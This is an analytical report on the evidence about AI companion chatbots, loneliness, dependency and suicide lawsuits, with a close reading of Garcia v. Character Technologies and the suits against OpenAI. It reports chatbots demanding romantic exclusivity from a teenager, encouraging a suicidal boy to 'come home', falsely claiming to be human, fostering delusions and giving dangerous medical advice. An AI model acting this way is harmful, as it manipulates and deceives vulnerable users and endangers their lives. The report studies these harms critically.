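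The sudden timing makes it very likely that the change caused the distress. Cause is hard to establish for most other reports in this field. But people who post on a forum in the week after an unpopular update are not typical users, and the posts can't show how long the distress lasted. GPT-4's replacement similarly upset some ChatGPT users. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to extreme attachment, cites an analysis of the Reddit community MyBoyfriendIsAI, whose members grieved when one model version replaced another.

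The same researchers asked active Replika users how they would feel if they lost various things. The users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, including their favourite apps, game characters and cars, though less than a beloved pet. They didn't expect to be noticeably more disappointed about losing it than about losing other technology. They also felt closer to it than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users ranked their chatbot below every human relationship on the list, even acquaintances and strangers. People who want a close relationship are more likely to install Replika, so the app's design may explain only part of this difference.

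In 2023, the company removed a feature after a regulator raised concerns about vulnerable people, and the removal distressed some of its most attached users. Other safety changes, such as suddenly removing a character's jealousy, could have a similar effect on users who love that character.

### Evidence that companions help

Many users describe the opposite experience. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas and three colleagues collected App Store reviews of five companion apps and ChatGPT. Loneliness came up in 19.5% of 14,440 Replika reviews and 0.4% of ChatGPT reviews. Replika reviewers who mentioned it gave an average of 4.7 stars, against 4.0 for the rest, and most mentioned it gratefully. But disappointed users may delete an app without reviewing it.

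The researchers therefore ran experiments. In one, participants rated their loneliness before and after a single session in which they chatted with an AI companion, talked to a stranger, watched videos online or did nothing. The companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger did, and more than watching videos. In another experiment, people used a companion daily for a week. Each conversation brought some relief, but the benefits did not accumulate from day to day.

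To learn why companion chatbots made people feel less lonely, the researchers compared a caring companion they had built with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a much simpler chatbot. People felt less lonely mainly because they felt heard, and how well the chatbot performed mattered less. The researchers found the benefit again in a last experiment, where they measured loneliness only after the chat because asking the same question twice can lead people to guess that they should report an improvement.

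These are good experiments, but they only measure how people feel shortly after a supportive chat, not what happens when the companion replaces time with friends. In a later trial by Li, Folk and colleagues, which De Freitas also reviews, people texted daily with either a supportive chatbot or a randomly assigned human peer. Texting with a human reduced loneliness more. De Freitas points out that the human pairs had met briefly face to face and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations, so the comparison slightly favoured the human peers. In a six-week study of college students, a wellness-oriented companion improved well-being compared with no app and made students feel more connected to their university.

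In *Loneliness and Suicide Mitigation for Students Using GPT3-Enabled Chatbots* (2024), Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. They were lonelier than typical students, but many felt that the app gave them a lot of support. Thirty (3%) reported that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts or kept them from acting on those thoughts. The researchers had not asked about this directly, so more students might have reported it if asked.

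We have no good reason to doubt that these thirty people meant what they wrote, and they know best what they felt. Their answers show that some users credit the app with keeping them alive, but a survey like this can't establish how many would have died or attempted suicide without it. Suicidal crises often pass, and a student without Replika might have phoned a friend. Suppose the researchers had also surveyed 1,000 equally lonely students who didn't use the app. If thirty of them had credited a pet or a helpline with keeping them alive, Replika would look no better than what people otherwise turn to. If only five had, it would look much better.

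The survey also couldn't include anyone who had died, and it probably missed most students who had felt worse and deleted the app. Reports of harm have the same limits. The posts that Laestadius and colleagues read have no comparison group either, so they can't show that those users would have been happier without Replika. It is inconsistent to accept one set of testimony as proof and dismiss the other as anecdote.

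### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran the first large trial to last a month, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Over four weeks, 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked, which made nine groups. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as being unable to cut back.

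The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported several differences between the groups, including slightly more loneliness among people assigned to personal topics. A revised version reported no significant effects of either voice or topic. Accounts based on the first version still circulate.

People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whatever group they were in. News reports usually mention this finding, but the trial did not randomly assign how much people used the chatbot. Those who talked for half an hour instead of five minutes may have done so because they were already having a hard time.

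The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could compare voice with text but couldn't show whether using ChatGPT for a month is better or worse than not using it. And it tested a general assistant, not a companion app with an affectionate character.

### A model with adjustable warmth

A British team came closer to testing what distinguishes companion chatbots from general ones. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted how strongly Llama 3.1 70B, a general model from Meta, behaved as if it sought a relationship with the user. They used a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that software adds to or subtracts from the model's internal activity while it generates text. Adding the vector made the model show more personality and simulated emotion, talk about itself and express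 interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The vector's effect was harder for users to override through conversation than an instruction in a system prompt.

The main trial began with 2,028 UK adults chosen to match the census. Each was randomly assigned one of five versions of the model, from very cold to very warm, and talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether they discussed emotional topics or politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. About 90% of participants finished. The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones. Most measures use a scale from 0 to 100, but the last two are in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people differ from one another.

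| Measure | Difference with a warmer model |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as more of a friend than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 points |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Relying on the AI or wishing to consult it | +2.7 points |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 points |
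| Emotional health (mood, anxiety, well-being) | 0.00 SD |
| Social health (loneliness, social ties) | +0.04 SD, not significant |

The study assigned participants to the warm or cold versions at random, so the model's warmth caused the extra attachment. Participants might have been sad that a pleasant, paid study was ending, but everyone received the same pay, so that can't explain the gap between versions. The increases were modest. The study found no health benefit, and the margin of error for emotional health was only 0.05 SD in each direction, so a month of warmth neither improved nor damaged the average person's mental health by much.

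Participants stayed attached to the warm versions even as the appeal faded. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. Their sadness at the end of each week rose over the month, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to addiction, in which a person can crave something they no longer enjoy much.

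They then looked at individuals and found that 23% of participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. They call this "dependency formation", which sounds more clinical than it is, because the label only describes the direction in which two sets of ratings moved. Someone whose sadness rating rose from 20 to 25 could qualify. The comparison between groups is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When the warm version also discussed emotional topics, as companions do, there was about one extra case for every 11 people.

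At the end, participants could take extra time to write the AI a goodbye, and about 44% did. In a separate study where people had talked to the model only once, the odds of writing one were about half as high. Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version, and people found the warmest one somewhat off-putting. The typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the version that produced the most attachment.

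People who discussed emotional topics with an AI every day for a month ended with worse emotional health than those who debated politics with it. The difference was very small (0.06 SD), and the comparison with people who had talked to the AI only once suggests that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than caused harm.

### Three weeks with Replika

Unlike these two trials, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) used a companion app. The researchers assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants took daily screenshots as proof and uploaded them weekly, and 155 finished. The games are a useful comparison because they also fill time, involve words and reward daily visits.

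Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, on a general measure of social health or on how people rated their relationships with family and friends. Halfway through, after a week, its users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the games group, averaging 1.95 compared with 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 5. The difference was gone by day 21. The temporary increase could mean that the chatbot made people miss human company, or that talking about feelings makes people notice them.

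With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only fairly large effects, of roughly 0.45 SD, and would have missed effects as small as those in the British trial. The result suggests that a few weeks of using Replika won't seriously damage an ordinary person's friendships or greatly reduce their loneliness, but it can't rule out smaller changes in either direction.

The participants who most wanted company at the start were the most likely to attribute a mind or feelings to Replika. Those who did reported larger, mostly positive effects on their social lives, but their scores on the separate social health questionnaire were no different. People who see a companion as humanlike may therefore overestimate how much it helps them, or the questionnaire may have missed a real effect.

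### When lonely people use companions more

The trials lasted three or four weeks, but people may use a companion for years. To study longer periods, researchers have to follow people who chose to use one, and any link they find between companion use and loneliness may arise because loneliness leads people to use companions.

Suppose that 200 of a town's 1,000 residents are lonely, and that an app with no effect on loneliness attracts 40% of them and 10% of the others.

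| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| App users | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Non-users | 120 | 720 | 14% |

Users are about three and a half times as likely as non-users to be lonely, even though the app has not affected anyone's loneliness. Suppose instead that the app helps, and 20 of its 80 lonely users stop feeling lonely. The share of users who are lonely falls to 38%, still far above the 14% among non-users, so a survey of the town would make the app look harmful even though it reduced loneliness.

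Loneliness may also lead to heavy use. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas and colleagues, reports that in the Cleverbot conversations it examined, those in which users mentioned being lonely lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 minutes for the others. If lonely people talk for longer, long conversations will be associated with loneliness in any dataset, including the one from MIT and OpenAI, even if the conversations don't cause it.

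Surveying the same people repeatedly lets researchers see which change comes first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that between 26% and 30% had used a chatbot socially in any four-month period, for example to ask for advice on life decisions.

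Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated than before tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who had increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. These results suggest that isolation and chatbot use may increase each other. But the evidence that chatbot use increases isolation rests on a single question about emotional isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted a loss of connection. The evidence is therefore stronger that loneliness leads to chatbot use than the reverse. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

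The Stanford-led study *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it heavily at the start tended to remain heavy users, and they came to use the characters more for companionship. People who were more involved with the chatbots at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatting displacing human company.

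The associations are small. App use one SD above average went with 0.17 SD less time with other people, which in turn went with a drop in well-being of about 0.02 SD. Initial app use did not directly predict well-being a year later. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't distinguish users who had always seen few people from those who had given up seeing friends for a chatbot.

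Nearly two-thirds of the original participants didn't return, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. Those who had used the chatbots most intensively at the start were less likely to come back. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can show what happened to the people who left. The study could underestimate the harm if the worst-affected users dropped out, or overestimate it if people who had got better lost interest.

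### Who fared worse

Because the average effects are small, it matters more whether some groups do much worse. The evidence is clearest for people with few friends, though it is only a correlation. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes an earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users by the same research group. Overall, intensive use went with slightly better well-being, but among people with small social networks it went with worse well-being, most of all when they were mainly looking for companionship. People who told the chatbots more sensitive things also felt worse, whereas confiding in another person usually goes with feeling better.

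Just under 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but about half described the chatbot with words like "friend" or "romantic partner", and more than 80% of the chat sessions that users donated involved emotional or social support. Asking users about their motives at sign-up would therefore miss most of those who later confide in a character.

Loneliness alone is a limited guide to how people respond to companion chatbots. In the Replika trial, people who were lonelier at the start were no more likely to see the chatbot as humanlike, but people who wanted company were. Liu and colleagues surveyed regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. *Irresponsible Counselors* mentions one of the groups they identified, "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but scored higher on problematic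 use. These users can't be classed simply as helped or harmed by the app.

Outcomes also vary with attachment style, a person's habitual way of relating to those they depend on. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier at the end, and people who trusted the chatbot more became more dependent on it. De Freitas suggests that when a chatbot's support becomes unreliable, for example because an update changes it, users may grow anxious about the relationship and seek more reassurance. A chatbot that alternates between affectionate and resentful messages might have the same effect, but no trial has tested this.

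The trials provide very little evidence about mental illness. Guingrich and Graziano found that people with more mental health problems were more likely to see Replika as humanlike, but only in a statistical model that used 20 characteristics to explain the answers of 78 people. Such a model can easily pick up chance patterns, and the link did not appear in their more cautious analysis. None of the trials described here recruited people because they had psychosis, severe depression or recent suicidal thoughts.

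All of them also recruited only adults, which is a serious gap because many teenagers use companions. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in which 72% had tried an AI companion and a third had discussed something important or serious with one instead of a person. De Freitas argues that adolescents may be especially susceptible to a chatbot's displays of need because their social sensitivity develops before their impulse control, and that older people who have lost relatives or pets may have nobody else to look after. Both ideas are reasonable, but no trial has tested either.

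### Why trials haven't tested jealousy

The main studies compared the following things.

| Study | System | What differed between groups |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | Companions, including one the researchers built | A companion, a person, videos or nothing; how caring the chatbot was |
| Fang and colleagues | General assistant (ChatGPT) | Text or voice; topic |
| Kirk and colleagues | General model with adjusted warmth | Warmth, topic, memory |
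| Guingrich and Graziano | Companion app (Replika) | Replika or word games |
| *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* | Any chatbot people used socially | No assigned groups |
| Zhang and colleagues | Companion app (Character.AI) | No assigned groups |

None of these studies compared people who received jealous messages, or false claims about their relatives, with people who didn't. The farewell experiments varied manipulative messages, but only at the end of one session with a chatbot participants hadn't used before. So nobody has measured how jealous messages affect users' marriages, loneliness or mental health. A null result for "companion use" doesn't show that such messages are harmless, because most of the conversations studied were probably friendly.

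The British trial comes closest to a direct test of jealousy, but its steering vector changed several behaviours at once. It increased simulated emotion, talk about the model's own life, interest in the user and sycophancy, and any of these could have caused the extra attachment. On a standard test, sycophancy rose from 37% at the coldest setting the researchers tried to 89% at the warmest, both slightly beyond the range used in the trial. Testing jealousy directly would require two equally warm versions of a companion that differ only in how they respond when the user mentions a partner or a friend.

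Researchers could run such a test on healthy adults who know roughly what to expect, but they couldn't ethically run it on the vulnerable users it most concerns. An ethics committee has to weigh the risk to participants against what researchers may learn, and it is hard to justify deliberately telling a suicidal person that their family doesn't love them. Consent doesn't solve the problem, because someone in a crisis may not be able to judge the risk, and a full explanation beforehand would change how the messages affect them.

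In their trial, Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button that ended the conversation and alerted the team, sent them educational material every week and explained the study's purpose at the end. Participants pressed the button only for technical faults. Guingrich and Graziano asked people not to tell Replika anything sensitive. These sensible precautions made the trials safer than ordinary use, where people may confide in a chatbot alone at night with nobody monitoring them.

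Trial size also limits what researchers can learn about vulnerable users. If 5% of the people in a trial of 2,000 were severely lonely, an even split would put 50 of them in each group, and the researchers could reliably detect only an effect larger than half a standard deviation. Rare, serious harms are even harder to detect. If none of the 2,000 participants came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 15 in 10,000, which would mean thousands of people on an app with millions of users.

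A company could avoid some of these problems by testing the removal of jealousy instead of exposing people to it. It could randomly give half the users of an existing jealous character a version that responds kindly when they mention their family, introduce the change gradually, and follow both groups for some months. Nobody would receive worse messages than before. Chai randomly assigned its users to different chatbots in 2022 to see which ones kept them chatting, so the technical means exist. It would only need to add questions about how users were sleeping and whom they had seen that week.

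## What deaths and lawsuits can show about cause

Trials with a few thousand healthy adults can't show whether chatbots contribute to something as rare as a death. The evidence about deaths comes from individual cases, most of which became public through lawsuits. These cases can show in detail what a chatbot wrote to someone who later died, but it is much harder to tell from them whether the person would have lived without the chatbot.

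### Sewell Setzer and a character called Daenerys

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024, after talking to characters on Character.AI for more than ten months. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed the company's model. These facts come from Judge Anne Conway's ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. She took them from Garcia's complaint and assumed they were true, as courts do when a defendant asks them to dismiss a case before trial.

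Sewell talked mostly to characters from the fantasy series *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen, and some of those conversations were sexual. He also talked to characters who played a teacher and a "licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is a form of talking therapy). According to the complaint, he was addicted to the app within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his room, left the school basketball team, and later began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. In an undated journal entry, he wrote that he felt he had fallen in love with Daenerys and could not go a day without her, and that when they were apart they both "get really depressed and go crazy".

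His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist didn't know about Character.AI and thought social media was the cause.

In one exchange, Sewell told the Daenerys character that the world was cruel and he was meaningless in it, but that he would keep living and try to get back to her. He asked her not to hurt herself either. The character promised, then asked him to stay loyal and faithful and added, "Don't entertain the romantic or sexual interests of other women." This was a plain demand for exclusivity, made to a child, but Sewell had also named the character as a reason to go on living. The attachment may have isolated him and also, for a time, kept him going.

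On 23 February his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. Five days later he found it and promised Daenerys that he would come home to her. The character asked him to come "as soon as possible, my love". He asked what would happen if he could come home right now, and it answered, "please do my sweet king". He died soon afterwards. (The court's order misprints the year of these messages as 2025.)

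"Please do" is an ordinary answer to that question in a love story about a separated couple, but a terrible one given what Sewell had written about wanting to live or die. The excerpts in the ruling don't show whether the text the model was continuing still included any of those earlier messages.

### The ruling of May 2025

The defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit, and that Character.AI was not a product. They compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected, and argued that users had a right to receive the characters' messages. They also warned that a ruling against them could have a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, according to an Associated Press report on the Free Speech Center's website.

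Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", because the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She drew on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett had asked whether a human still makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to an AI tool.

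Free-speech advocates objected. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the advocacy group FIRE, calls the analysis "cursory". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's law blog, is also scathing, but notes that the words "at this stage" could encourage the defence to raise the argument again. Conway had postponed the question without ruling that a chatbot's messages lack protection.

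Conway's ruling on whether the app was a product bears more directly on emotional manipulation. Under strict product liability, a company can be responsible for a defective product even if it wasn't careless, but courts don't usually treat words or ideas as products. Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia complained about its design, but not where she complained about ideas expressed in the conversations. Garcia's design complaints included that the app didn't check users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering, and had no way to exclude indecent content. Conway reasoned that the harmful exchanges were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

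A jealous message is hard to classify under this scheme. Its words are content, but a company makes a design choice when it instructs a character to be possessive or trains it to keep people chatting. Whether a claim over such a message succeeds could therefore depend on evidence about system prompts and reward models.

Florida law doesn't usually hold one party responsible for another's suicide. It makes an exception for those who take custody of someone, such as a hospital, but Garcia conceded that Character.AI had no physical custody of her son. Conway still found that the defendants had a duty, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She also allowed claims that the company had failed to warn of the dangers, that it had misled users with characters that insisted they were real people, and that Google had aided it. She dismissed the claim that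 the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia, partly because they had not directed any of the conduct at her.

Conway allowed the case to continue but did not decide whether the app had caused Sewell's death. On 7 January 2026, before any trial, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) quotes the phrase "mediated settlement in principle" from a filing and reports that the agreements also covered suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen it for good cause. None of the filings disclosed the terms, according to Newser's *Google to Settle Suit Alleging Chatbot Pushed Teen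 to Suicide*.

### The later suits

OpenAI now faces far more of these suits than the companion apps did. On 3 February 2026 a judge in San Francisco coordinated 12 suits against it, according to an order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a local report. Coordination lets one judge manage shared work such as document requests and witness interviews, but it doesn't require a single trial, and each family still has to prove what happened in its own case.

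The number of lawsuits is still rising. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 new complaints in two days of October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, four from individuals and one from a mother who wants to represent a class of children whose data OpenAI collected.

The lawyers who asked for coordination had sorted the first eight suits into five about deaths, including those of two minors, and three about people who had survived. All eight involved the model GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025. The shared timing could point to a fault in that model, or it could reflect which clients the lawyers agreed to represent.

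The table sorts 17 private suits against OpenAI by their main allegation. They are those first eight and nine later ones.

| Main allegation | Suits |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT contributed to a user's suicide | 7 |
| ChatGPT caused or worsened delusions or psychosis in a user who survived | 6 |
| ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice | 2 |
| ChatGPT encouraged a user who attacked others | 1 |
| OpenAI collected children's data unlawfully | 1 |

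These suits include fewer than half of the 33 coordinated cases, so the proportions may differ among the rest. Some suits fit more than one row. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, for example, a man alleges that the chatbot deepened his delusions and then encouraged him to attempt suicide.

Several suits do not involve simulated affection. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports parents' allegation that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept their daughter alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a man's allegation that ChatGPT's bad advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, made him delay treatment for a blood clot in his lungs.

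Other cases concern long conversations about ideas. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. According to Focal News, his family's suit alleges that ChatGPT began acting as a philosophy mentor after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and continued when he expressed suicidal thoughts. The suit doesn't appear to involve romance or jealousy.

Of these cases, Garcia's has the clearest example of a chatbot demanding romantic exclusivity. A suit against Google also involves simulated love. The father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American who died by suicide in October 2025, alleges that the Gemini chatbot had convinced his son that he was on a secret mission to free his sentient AI wife. In Colorado, a 13-year-old girl who died in November 2023 had confided in one Character.AI character and had sexual conversations with others, which the chatbots often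 started. In its messages to Adam Raine, ChatGPT presented itself as the only one who really saw him, though not as a lover. The general allegations in the coordinated cases concern agreement, human-like empathy and a design that can displace other relationships. We can therefore learn more from the suits about sycophancy and failed safeguards than about jealousy.

### Four claims about cause

According to the petition for coordination, each of the five people who died in the first eight cases did so "as the result of ChatGPT caused harms". That phrase combines four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

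| Claim | Evidence that can support it | What often stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot wrote the message | Complete chat logs | What came before a short excerpt |
| The message was harmful | The surrounding conversation; clinicians' knowledge of how people in crisis react | How this user understood it |
| It contributed to the death | The user's own words; timing; changes after use began | The effect of illness or other events at the same time |
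| The person would otherwise have lived | Medical history; expert judgement | What would have happened without the chatbot |

Chat logs nearly settle the first claim and are usually the best evidence for the second. They are weaker evidence of what the user was thinking, because people don't tell a chatbot everything. A message can also be harmful without contributing to a death, for example if the user ignored it.

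A user's medical history can support either side of a lawsuit. Someone who had attempted suicide before using a chatbot might have died even if they had never used one. But the same history makes a harmful message more dangerous, and the company might have been able to learn about it from the chats. The lack of a mental health diagnosis doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the death, since many people who die by suicide were never diagnosed.

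A chatbot reply sent minutes before a death is more likely to have influenced it than one sent months before. But someone who has already decided to die may open the app to say goodbye, in which case the last conversation did not cause the death. Gradual changes are often more informative, for example if a person's sleep or friendships got worse as they used the app more and improved when they took a break.

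Expert witnesses can combine these kinds of evidence. A psychiatrist might interview relatives, read the medical records and the full logs, and judge whether the messages increased the risk. That judgment is an estimate, but it may be enough in an American civil case, where the plaintiff has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not.

In Sewell's case, the evidence for the first claim is strong. The complaint quotes specific messages, which Character.AI could have checked against its own records. The second claim is also easy to support, since clinicians can conclude without a study that an adult-seeming partner should not demand sexual loyalty from a 14-year-old. On the third, Sewell described a painful dependence in his journal, and in his last messages he treated "coming home" to the character as a goal, so the relationship likely played some part. But he was also in treatment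 for anxiety and had just lost his phone, and the therapist who diagnosed him could not take the app into account. The public evidence can't establish the fourth claim.

In Pierre's case, the evidence for the first claim is again saved conversations, which journalists have read. The messages were harmful in context because Eliza promised a suicidal man a shared life in paradise. They plausibly contributed to his death, but the evidence is weaker than in Sewell's case because Pierre's obsession and withdrawal began long before he used the app, and no journal or clinical report is public. The main evidence for the fourth claim is his widow's belief that he would still be alive if he had not talked to Eliza.

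The fourth claim is sometimes easier to support. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who had begun having episodes of confusion, fell while hurrying to catch a train and later died of his injuries. He was on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", a flirtatious Meta chatbot that had repeatedly told him it was a real woman and had given him an address. He had no other known reason to make the journey. After a suicide, by contrast, investigators have to judge how one influence among several affected a person's state of mind.

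### What base rates can and can't show

Some users of any very popular product will die by suicide even if the product has no effect on them. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports that this came to about 1.2 million people, out of more than 800 million weekly users. Like the company's figures on psychosis, this estimate doesn't show whether the chatbot had made anyone feel worse.

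Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 of these users die by suicide each year, which is close to the worldwide average for the general population. The expected number of deaths is then:

800,000,000 × 10 ÷ 100,000 = 80,000 a year, or about 1,500 a week

Many people who die by suicide would have used ChatGPT shortly before they died, some of them to talk about their despair. So a few dozen lawsuits, or even a few thousand, can't show that the chatbot increases the overall number of suicides.

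The large total also can't show that the chatbot is safe. If the chatbot raised the number of suicides by 1%, 800 more people would die each year, and nobody would notice the increase among 80,000 deaths. It could also prevent 800 deaths a year without anyone noticing.

A small group can also be at much higher risk while the total number of deaths hardly changes. Suppose 10,000 of the users are in a severe crisis and receive replies that encourage them to die. Without the replies, 100 of them would have died, but the replies triple the risk. All these figures are invented.

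| Users | Deaths if the replies have no effect | Deaths if the replies triple the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The 10,000 who receive harmful replies | 100 | 300 |
| Everyone else | 79,900 | 79,900 |
| Total | 80,000 | 80,200 |

The total rises by only 0.25%, but 200 of the 300 deaths in the first group would not have happened without the replies. If a court knew only that a death was in this group, the chance that the replies made the difference would be two in three. If a message multiplies the risk by R, it accounts for 1 − 1/R of the deaths among people who receive it, which is more than half when R is greater than 2. Nobody has measured R for any kind of chatbot message.

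Base rates are therefore useful against the argument that a product must be dangerous because some of its users have died, but they are of little use in deciding a particular case. Thousands of people die in road accidents every year in cars with good brakes, but an investigator still has to inspect the brakes of the car that crashed. Someone investigating whether a chatbot contributed to a death likewise has to read the conversation.

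### The companies' defences

Defendants often argue that the user was already ill, as OpenAI did about Adam Raine. If he was, it is harder to show that he would otherwise have lived, but the messages could still have harmed him. The plaintiffs in the coordinated cases argue that a design which imitates human empathy is foreseeably harmful to vulnerable people, and under a long-standing rule of American injury law, a victim's unusual fragility doesn't excuse the defendant. The man with bipolar disorder makes his illness part of his complaint, alleging that the chatbot had no safeguards for someone in his condition.

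This defence doesn't fit every case. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents Mathias Habib's family, describes him as a healthy boy with no history of mental health problems and says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If that is right, the family has a stronger argument that the conversations contributed to his death. But this account comes from the family's lawyers, and teenagers often hide their distress.

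Companies also point out that their chatbots recommended help. OpenAI said ChatGPT did this more than 100 times in Adam's case. This is evidence against the claim that ChatGPT only encouraged him. It also shows that the system repeatedly detected danger, which makes it harder to argue that it was unforeseeable.

OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms, which require minors to have a parent's consent and forbid users from bypassing its safeguards. The family's lawyer answered that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act. Garcia responded to contract-based arguments by disaffirming (cancelling) any agreement Sewell had made with Character.AI, as the law often allows for minors. A breach of terms might reduce a company's legal responsibility, but it does not affect whether a message contributed to a death.

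OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service, so the strict rules for products don't apply. The families reply, much as Garcia did, that choices such as putting emotional intimacy before safety are design defects. However, Conway's ruling under Florida law doesn't bind the California court. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is likely to be weaker when a user has told the chatbot directly that he wants to die.

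### What a settlement leaves undecided

A settlement ends a case without deciding any of the four claims. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because it wants to avoid legal costs, bad publicity or the release of internal documents. A family may accept to avoid years of hearings about their child's death. Even if the amount Character.AI and Google agreed to pay were public, it would be poor evidence of what caused Sewell's death.

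The settlement also left the legal questions open. Other judges can follow Conway's reasoning or reject it. FIRE explains that defendants in federal court cannot automatically appeal right away when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. This case settled before there was a final judgment that the defendants could have appealed.

At a trial, experts for both sides could have examined the full conversations, Sewell's medical records and the company's documents about how it trained its characters. Without one, the public knows his relationship with Daenerys mostly through excerpts his mother's lawyers chose.

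## Safeguards, regulation and their results

Since 2025, companies and lawmakers have introduced crisis protocols, break reminders, age limits and notices that a chatbot is not human, without waiting for a trial to establish what caused these deaths. Few of these measures address what a companion chatbot may write about a user's wife or children.

A safeguard can change only the step it acts on. The table applies seven safeguards to Eliza's statement to Pierre that his family was dead. The answers in the last column are judgements, because nobody has rerun the conversation.

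| Safeguard | What it changes | Could it have stopped "They are dead"? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions against jealousy and claims about real relatives | The text the model continues | Probably, for as long as the model followed them |
| A training goal other than engagement | Which replies are likely, or which one the app sends | Possibly |
| Neutral goodbyes | The reply when a user leaves | No, because he was asking about his family |
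| Breaks in long conversations | How long a conversation runs | Only if the app also cleared the earlier text |
| Detection of distress | What the app does after a worrying message | Only if his fears for his family had triggered it |
| Referral to people | Whom the user talks to next | No, though someone else could have answered his fears |
| Age limits | Who can use the app | No, because he was in his thirties |

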